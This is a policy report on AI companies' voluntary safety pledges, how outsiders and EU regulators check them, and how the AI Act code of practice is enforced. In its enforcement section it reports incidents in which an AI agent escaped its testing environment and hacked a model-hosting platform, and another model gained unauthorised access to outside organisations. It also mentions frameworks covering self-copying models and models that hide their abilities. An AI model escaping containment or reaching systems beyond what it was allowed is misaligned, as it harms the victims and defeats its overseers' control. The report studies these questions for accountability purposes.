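A company can also design its own reassuring label instead of joining a scheme. The EU restricted this practice in Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026. The directive expands the list of practices that are always illegal to include displaying a sustainability label that neither comes from a public authority nor is based on a certification scheme.

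The certification scheme must be open to all companies able to meet its requirements, and its owner must consult experts and other interested parties about those requirements. The scheme also needs a procedure for suspending or withdrawing the label from companies that break the rules. Whoever monitors compliance must be independent of both the scheme's owner and the company. Responsible Care would not have met this independence requirement in its early years, when members assessed themselves.

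The directive defines a sustainability label as a voluntary mark that promotes a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics. Its examples of social characteristics include working conditions, respect for human rights and animal welfare. This definition might cover a seal for "ethically built AI", but it is much less clear that it would cover a seal about biological-weapons testing.

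Another new rule requires a company that advertises its future environmental performance to have a detailed, public plan with measurable targets and deadlines. An independent expert must regularly check progress and make the findings available to consumers. This rule would suit frontier safety promises well, but the directive places no equivalent duty on a developer that promises to strengthen its safeguards before its models become more dangerous.

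Genuine labels can mislead as well. *Court rules supermarket chain EDEKA misled consumers* (Barthoff, 2026) describes a case about margarine that the German chain sold under the label of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, an international certification scheme. The Hamburg Regional Court found that EDEKA had misled customers by promoting the palm oil as sustainable without clearly explaining the scheme's standards. By the same reasoning, a developer with a certificate for its management procedures could mislead customers by presenting it as proof that its models are safe.

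### Monitoring bodies for data protection codes

Unlike consumer law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, makes a specific organisation responsible for detecting when a company breaks its code. Under Article 40, trade associations can write codes on how their members handle personal data and submit them to a regulator for approval. A code for private companies must have a monitoring body, which the regulator accredits under Article 41.

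To gain accreditation, a monitoring body must show that it is independent, knows the subject and has no conflict of interest. It also needs procedures for assessing which companies are eligible, reviewing their compliance and handling complaints. If a member breaks the code, the body must take appropriate action, such as suspending or excluding the company, and must tell the regulator what it did and why.

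If a monitoring body fails to act on breaches, the regulator can withdraw its accreditation and fine it up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. TRUSTe, by comparison, paid $200,000 for its missed reviews. Members have a reason to avoid exclusion, because regulators consider membership of an approved code when setting fines.

The Belgian regulator approved one such code, for cloud computing companies, in 2021 and accredited a body called SCOPE Europe to monitor it. SCOPE Europe or another monitoring body may have suspended or excluded a member for breaking a GDPR code, but no such case is widely known. The GDPR requires these bodies to report sanctions to the regulator but not to the public, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether members are complying or their monitor is lenient.

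A monitoring body for an AI safety code would need the right to read Pellam's test records without waiting for a complaint. It would also have to publish any exclusion from the code, so that customers could tell if Pellam kept advertising a membership it had lost.

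## AI company pledges and the outsiders who checked them (2023 to 2026)

An industry code under the GDPR needs a monitoring body with a duty to act on breaches. The pledges that AI companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024 had no such body, so academics, campaigners and journalists checked compliance instead. They could quickly tell when a promised document was late or missing, but they had no right to see a company's records, so they needed leaks to find out what it had done internally.

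### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made a set of promises to the Biden administration: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they undertook to:

- test their AI systems before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information about managing risks with one another, governments and researchers;
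- protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) against hackers and disloyal staff;
- help outsiders find and report weaknesses;
- develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI generated a piece of content;
- report publicly what their systems can do, where they fail and how people should use them;
- prioritise research on risks to society;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

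A second White House announcement in September added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

The companies promised to start immediately and continue until regulations on the same subjects took effect, so the pledges set no deadline. The July text also covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a company catching up with its rivals had no obligations under it. The September text instead compared a new model with the company's own best model.

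Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had promised to test their models without saying how the results would affect release decisions. Pellam could run its biological-weapons test, get an alarming result and release the model anyway without breaking its promise.

The Biden administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but it appointed no monitor, gave the public no way to complain and set no procedure for removing a company that broke its promises. The Trump administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place, so companies could keep citing them after the officials who had promised reminders left office.

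### The Seoul commitments

Companies made more definite promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 signatories. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four more companies joined later.

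Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and define them clearly enough to assess whether a model had crossed one. Each company also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

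The text also allowed companies to change their approach if they published their reasons, and to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Companies had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders helped check whether they were following their frameworks, so a company could satisfy that clause by saying that no outsiders were involved.

Like the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments had no monitor, complaints route or removal rule. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's list of published frameworks included ten of the 16 original signatories. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai were absent. The UN Global Compact would have labelled such companies "non-communicating" and eventually removed them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)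 page records only one update, the addition of new signatories in February 2025, so a company that never published a framework can still cite its place on an official list.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum five days after the first White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it assesses the safety of its models throughout their life, and that these assessments may lead it to delay or suspend a release. It must also agree to help fund the Forum for at least three years.

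The page describes how a company joins but gives no grounds for expelling one and mentions no later check that members still qualify. The Forum's bylaws may contain an expulsion rule, but the Forum does not appear to have published them or expelled any member.

The Frontier Model Forum would also have little incentive to punish a member. According to its *Our mission* page, representatives of the member companies make up its board and the companies' fees fund it. Directors would be voting to punish a fellow director's company and give up its fees. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had a similar board and went more than a decade without expelling any company under Responsible Care.

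### Scoring the White House signatories

A year after the first pledges, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. Wang, Huang and colleagues assessed all 16 companies more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments' wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff could reach the weights. For each indicator, they looked for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, research papers and safety frameworks. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

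Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

| Company | Indicators satisfied, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% |
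| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 66.7% |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 36.7% |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% |

The average score was about 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with about 40% for the other companies. Forum members are mostly the companies that build the most advanced models, so they had the most to report, and their higher scores don't show that the Forum improved their conduct.

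Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators, and 11 companies satisfied none. (One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores work out at 17%.)

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Meta, one of the 11, would score zero whether it had excellent protections and kept quiet about them to avoid helping thieves, or had very few. The commitment was also a poor fit for some signatories, which mostly did not develop models. Wang and colleagues acknowledged these limits but argued that companies could safely reveal more, since at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators.

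A point can also mislead, because the company supplies the evidence for it. Pellam could publish a convincing account of a test it never ran and outscore an honest company that ran the test but didn't report it.

Some high scores were also easy to get. Companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking and similar measures, but half of them made no audio or image models and received most of those points automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

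The researchers disputed two companies' claims that they had kept their promises. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers' criteria required it to share something beyond what it told the public. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. The researchers could find both weaknesses by comparing the claims with the companies' own evidence. If a company had made up a suitable programme, this comparison would not have revealed it.

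Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they have done for each commitment, perhaps six months after making it, in a form that outsiders can verify. They praised Anthropic for a web page listing the actions it had taken on each of its commitments, but noted that the page did not prove the actions were sufficient.

### Public trackers

Wang and colleagues checked companies at a single point in time, whereas several organisations monitor them over time. The simplest tracker is METR's index of safety frameworks, which has fields for when each company published and last updated its framework.

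The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit that later accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53, also grades the content of the companies' frameworks. It launched its Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025, when the frameworks were due. According to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had specifically addressed serious risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. But the project concluded that companies had fallen short of their promises overall.

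The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of conduct. The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators, from testing to the treatment of whistleblowers, and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A to F in six areas, each deciding how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute publishes the average grades but keeps each expert's grades confidential.

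In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade of the nine companies, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute advised Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) to publish full safety frameworks. Both companies had promised in Seoul to do so by February 2025.

Mistral told Axios that the index's method penalises companies whose models anyone can download, since their customers can add their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns.

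A more basic limitation is that the grades measure how safe a company's practices seem, not whether it keeps its promises. A company that broke a demanding framework could still get a better grade than one that followed a weak one. The survey can fill gaps in the public record, but companies answer it themselves, so Pellam could tick the box for biological-weapons testing whether or not it had done any.

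Trackers can penalize companies only by embarrassing them, and the effect of that is hard to measure. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey for its AI Safety Index was already influencing discussions inside companies. Five of the nine companies had answered it, whereas early editions had attracted little interest. This is modest evidence that companies care about their grades, though it comes from Tegmark, who has a stake in the index.

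### Four disputed promises

In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would finish the final version in about three months. It missed that deadline in May, and The Midas Project noticed (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*). xAI published a final framework that August but does not appear to have explained the delay publicly.

Google's dispute was about what counts as a release. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public without a model card, the document where developers usually report safety tests. Google told TechCrunch that it had tested the model internally, that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In mid-April it published a short report, which several experts criticised for its lack of safety detail. In August, 60 British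 parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

Nobody disputed that Google released the report after the model. The Seoul text commits companies to assessing risks before deployment and being transparent about how they do so, but it sets no date for reporting on a particular model. Google could therefore defend its timing, even though people were using the model before they could read its safety results.

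Outsiders could spot both of these problems by looking for a document, but it took reporting by journalists to expose the next one. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the problem with access, and the government replied that the new agreements in Seoul "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

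OpenAI's most measurable promise, made in July 2023, was to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to Superalignment, a new team that would study how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team's two leaders resigned in May 2024, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune magazine then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20%.

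Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" on safety, but did not say how much computing power the team had received. In July 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. The original promise concerned one team's research on one problem, while the new one could include any work that OpenAI classed as safety. Altman presented the new wording as the old commitment, much as Pellam did when it quietly changed "every model" on its website.

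OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing how much computing power the team used. It did not, so the public had to rely on former employees and anonymous sources.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic have since loosened or withdrawn several promises in their frameworks. Fortune (2025) and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported OpenAI's changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of every revision since 2023.

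| Company and date | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release no model that presents more than a "medium" risk | May release a "high" risk model if it has taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Test models' ability to persuade people | No specific tests; usage rules and monitoring after release |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard for more dangerous models excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Standard excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state |
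| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Promises to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the update as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. The update added categories for models that might copy themselves or hide their abilities. But it also removed a limit on persuasion risk that the company was approaching. Axios noted that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, and under the old rules, one more step up would have blocked a release.

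OpenAI also said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous model, though it would publicly acknowledge the change. According to Fortune, this could apply even to models in the most dangerous category, "critical".

The outside review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and better on the risks of using a model inside the company. But it objected that the framework did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that the framework covered only threats that OpenAI could name and measure in advance.

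Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to apply it. The company said it did so because few employees could steal a model, and because the dangers in question were more likely to come from many people bypassing the safeguards on a released model. That may be right, but when a company redefines a standard just before it becomes binding, people have reason to suspect that it could not have met the old one.

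The February 2026 rewrite went much further by dropping the original policy's requirement, quoted by PC Gamer, that Anthropic "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic (2026) argued that tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the danger thresholds, that governments had become less interested in regulating AI safety, and that one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. On the last point, the research organisation RAND had described its highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible".

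Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It cited "heightened competition" in a press statement that Firstpost reported.

The new policy still promises delays, but only for models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. It also promises to delay if its safeguards are worse than those of competitors with such models and it has strong evidence that all of those competitors have contained the risk. In the more likely situation, where several companies are close together and some are careless, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

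Breaches of these promises are harder to catch than breaches of the original one, because an outsider would have to show what Anthropic believed about its competitors' secret projects. Anthropic also says it will often have to use its best judgement.

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. The Future of Life Institute's graders accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of changing the conditions under which they would pause, which the graders said had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. In Anthropic's defence, GovAI observed that the company had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

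The rewrite also made some of Anthropic's conduct easier to check. The company now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, so anyone can see if one is late. About once a year it must pay an outside reviewer to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. Employees can report breaches anonymously. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a serious safety risk, it has to tell its board but can choose whether to tell the public.

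### Changing a promise and claiming to keep it

Anthropic announced its February policy rewrite, explained it and left the old versions available. Anyone who reads the current policy can see that the company no longer promises to pause unconditionally. The change would mislead people only if Anthropic claimed to still make that promise.

It is harder to tell whether the old promise was misleading when Anthropic made it. The company had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but some critics say that employees had assured them it was binding. The promise was a false claim from the start if Anthropic's leaders always expected to drop it once it became expensive, but not if they sincerely intended to pause and later changed their minds. Only internal messages or testimony could show which is true, and there is no public evidence that they always expected to drop it.

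A company can also change its own framework while an older pledge stays on the record. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Neither company's current framework makes that promise unconditionally. They can reply that the Seoul text allows their approaches to evolve if they publish their reasons, which they did. But if that clause lets a company drop the central promise, the public learns very little from its signature. A developer that still advertises its signature should at least say which parts of the pledge it now follows.

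Anthropic's treatment of smaller goals is a better model. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and deadline of each goal that the company completes or significantly changes. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal, due by January 2027, of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The archive records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. Readers can compare the result with the original goal, but they still depend on Anthropic's own assessment that it succeeded.

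Anthropic paused in November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so investors do not always punish caution. Amodei described the delay as voluntary, and Anthropic could have skipped it without breaking any promise in its policy.

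## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025 to 2026)

The European Commission published the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is backed by a law that lets the AI Office, a department of the Commission, demand a company's test records, and lets the Commission fine a company that withholds them or lies about them. The AI pledges of 2023 and 2024 gave nobody the right to see such records.

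### How the code relates to the AI Act

The AI Act, passed in 2024, requires all companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

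These duties are broad. A provider has to evaluate its model, for example, but the Act does not specify which tests to run, who should run them or what to record. The code supplies that detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the code. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the European Commission promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. But the code creates no binding obligations of its own, as the law firm Paul Weiss points out in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

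Suppose Pellam signs the code and then skips its biological-weapons test. The Commission cannot fine it for breaking the code, only for breaking the Act. Pellam has probably broken both, because the Act requires testing for systemic risks, which include biological incidents. Other commitments in the code go further than the Act, and a company could break one of those without breaking the law.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission announced in July 2025 that, during the first year, it would not treat signatories as having broken the code if they had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing. During that year, a signature therefore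 showed only that a company intended to keep its commitments.

### Who signed

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. The best-known American signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

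xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. It had complained that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories.

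The list is enough to expose a false claim by a company like Larkfield, which never signed, but it is a poor record of who has left. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were on the first list in August 2025, so some names have since disappeared. The Commission's page doesn't explain why, and it doesn't include joining dates or the names of former signatories, which would help someone check an old claim. According to the page, new signatures can also take time to appear, so a company missing from the list could blame the delay for a while.

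### What a signatory has to produce

The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. Several require documents, and the AI Office sees much more of this documentation than the public does.

| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text, within five business days of the company finalising it | A summary, if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
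| Model report | The full text by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report first | A summary, on the same condition |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Any available reports, with the model report | Whatever the company or the evaluator chooses to publish |
| Serious incident report | A first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing, unless the company chooses to publish it |

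The framework resembles the ones that frontier developers already write for themselves, but signatories have less freedom to choose what it contains. It must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped its specific tests for persuasion in April 2025, three months before the code appeared. Because it signed the code, it must give the AI Office an assessment of harmful manipulation regardless of what its own framework covers.

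In the model report, a company explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It describes its evaluations, their results and its safeguards, and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Pellam would find it much harder to hide the missing test in this report than in a sentence on its website, because it would have to invent a method, results and transcripts, then send them to a regulator that can ask for more.

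Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the full process, or the company looked for suitable evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none.

The first exception resembles Pellam's promise to test only models "substantially more capable than the last", but a signatory has to justify its judgement to the AI Office. The second exception depends on who counts as qualified. The AI Office has held a workshop on this question and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

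After learning that its model was involved in an incident, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model), ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

One reason to keep many of these documents confidential is that a full account of how a model can be made to help with a biological weapon would be useful to someone building one. But confidentiality also prevents trackers such as The Midas Project, which rely on published material, from comparing what a company told the AI Office with what it told the public. If the AI Office misses a false statement in a model report, nobody outside the company is likely to catch it.

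### What happens to a signatory that breaks the code

Neither the Act nor the Commission's page on the code provides a procedure for removing a signatory, whereas a monitoring body for a GDPR code can exclude a member. The AI code's signatories have a joint taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, but its purpose is to help them apply the code consistently.

A signatory that breaks the code loses the benefits of signing. If Pellam doesn't follow the code, it can't use the code to prove that it complies with the Act, and must find some other proof. It may also lose a reduction in any fine, because the Commission has to take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. Both losses are modest, and neither arises until the AI Office notices the breach.

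The AI Office's legal powers are much stronger. It prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's analysis. If these don't resolve its concerns, it can:

- demand information and documents;
- obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it;
- require the company to correct a failure or reduce a risk;
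- in serious cases, ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

For Pellam's missing test, the first power matters most, because examining the model would not reveal whether Pellam had tested it.

A company that breaches the Act faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer quoted by Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, noted that the Commission can separately fine a company for giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. The Commission would not have to prove that the model was unsafe or that the company had failed in any other duty.

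Pellam's worldwide turnover is $5 billion, so its maximum fine would be $150 million. Since it gains $20 million by shipping a month early, the fine would deter it only if the chance of detection exceeded about 13%. That threshold is higher than under Britain's consumer law, but the AI Office receives a report on every new model from each signatory, whereas the British authority would first need a reason to look at Pellam. A recall could also cost Pellam far more than the fine if the model brings in most of its revenue.

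None of these fines is for falsely claiming to have signed the code or to follow it. The AI Act leaves such claims to European consumer law. But the AI Office could pursue Pellam over the missing test without considering its effect on customers' decisions, which a consumer authority would have to consider.

The two routes overlap when the AI Office formally requests information. The Act does not let the Commission fine Pellam for misleading shoppers with a false public claim that it tests every model, but the Commission can fine Pellam for repeating that claim in its reply to the request. This is the closest the Act comes to punishing a false performance claim, and it works only if the AI Office asks about a test that Pellam did not run.

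### Enforcement since August 2026

The first incidents to test the new powers happened shortly before those powers took effect. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks by itself, escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 31 July, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

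The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some developers of the most advanced models had received them, but she did not name any. The Office asked how the companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

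Companies must answer. If one doesn't, the Commission can send a second request, and then fine the company if it still fails to reply.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observed that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

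OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked both companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed afterwards.

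The question about every instance is the most useful of these for catching a company whose actions don't match its statements. The public already knew about the hacks of Hugging Face and the three other organisations because they had victims, but a model that escaped from one internal system into another might leave no trace outside the company. A developer that conceals such an incident now risks a fine for the concealment as well as for the incident.

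By early December, the AI Office had not announced formal proceedings or a fine against any provider of general-purpose models. The Commission was "currently assessing" replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, and Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, added that the decision might slip into January. Neither possible case is about a false claim to follow the code.

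The cases may fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before release. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption may prevent the AI Office from acting on the escapes. The Commission might reply that the duty to secure a model covers its escape, or that a version of the model was already on sale. If the lawyers are right, a company could break its promise under the code during testing and face no penalty under the Act, because the code commits signatories to managing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The exemption would not protect Pellam, which released its untested model to the public.

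The AI Office may also have too few staff. In 2026 it had 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. A model report may run to hundreds of pages, and a hurried reader would be less likely to notice that a promised test was missing.

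Insiders could make up for some of this. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for people who work with AI providers to report possible violations, and a separate channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model. An employee who knew that Pellam had skipped its test could tell the AI Office what to investigate.

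The Commission has also drafted procedural rules for these cases. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that it would normally have five years to impose a fine, but any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. That would help when a breach stays hidden until an employee leaves the company and discloses it.

The digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, has left these powers largely unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that, from 2 December 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. While the package was still a proposal,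 Lawfare's analysis found that the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over providers of general-purpose models.

### Whether the code is still voluntary

Critics of the code can argue that companies have no real choice about following it. The Act binds them whether they sign or not, and the European Commission has said that the code spells out the Act's requirements in more detail. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that has not signed could compare its own measures with the code's and explain any gaps, and they warn that it may receive more requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, concludes from those requests that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.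 On this view, Meta still has to do the work even though it did not sign.

The counter-argument is that companies can refuse the code, sign part of it or leave. Meta has faced no public penalty for refusing to sign, and xAI signed one chapter and rejected the other two. The code is stricter than the Act about who evaluates a company's most advanced models. The Act requires evaluations but lets the company's own staff do them, whereas the code requires outside evaluators unless an exception applies. A signatory that left would still have to test for biological-weapons risk, but it could stop letting independent experts check the results.

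No frontier developer is known to have left the AI code. The best precedent is Twitter, now called X, which left the EU's voluntary code of practice on disinformation in May 2023. Signatories of that code had promised measures such as working with fact-checkers and cutting off advertising money from sites that spread false stories. In February 2023 the Commission had criticised Twitter's first report under the strengthened version of the code for its lack of data.

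Twitter faced no penalty for leaving. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, wrote on the platform, "You can run but you can't hide", and added that the Digital Services Act would make fighting disinformation a legal obligation from August. That law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks, including those to public debate. In December 2023 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X, formerly Twitter, partly over how it handled manipulated information.

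In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers, keeping inadequate records of advertisements, and selling a blue "verified" tick, which the Commission found deceptive because anyone could buy one without X meaningfully checking who they were. The fine did not cover disinformation, and the investigation into manipulated information was still open more than two and a half years after X had left the code.

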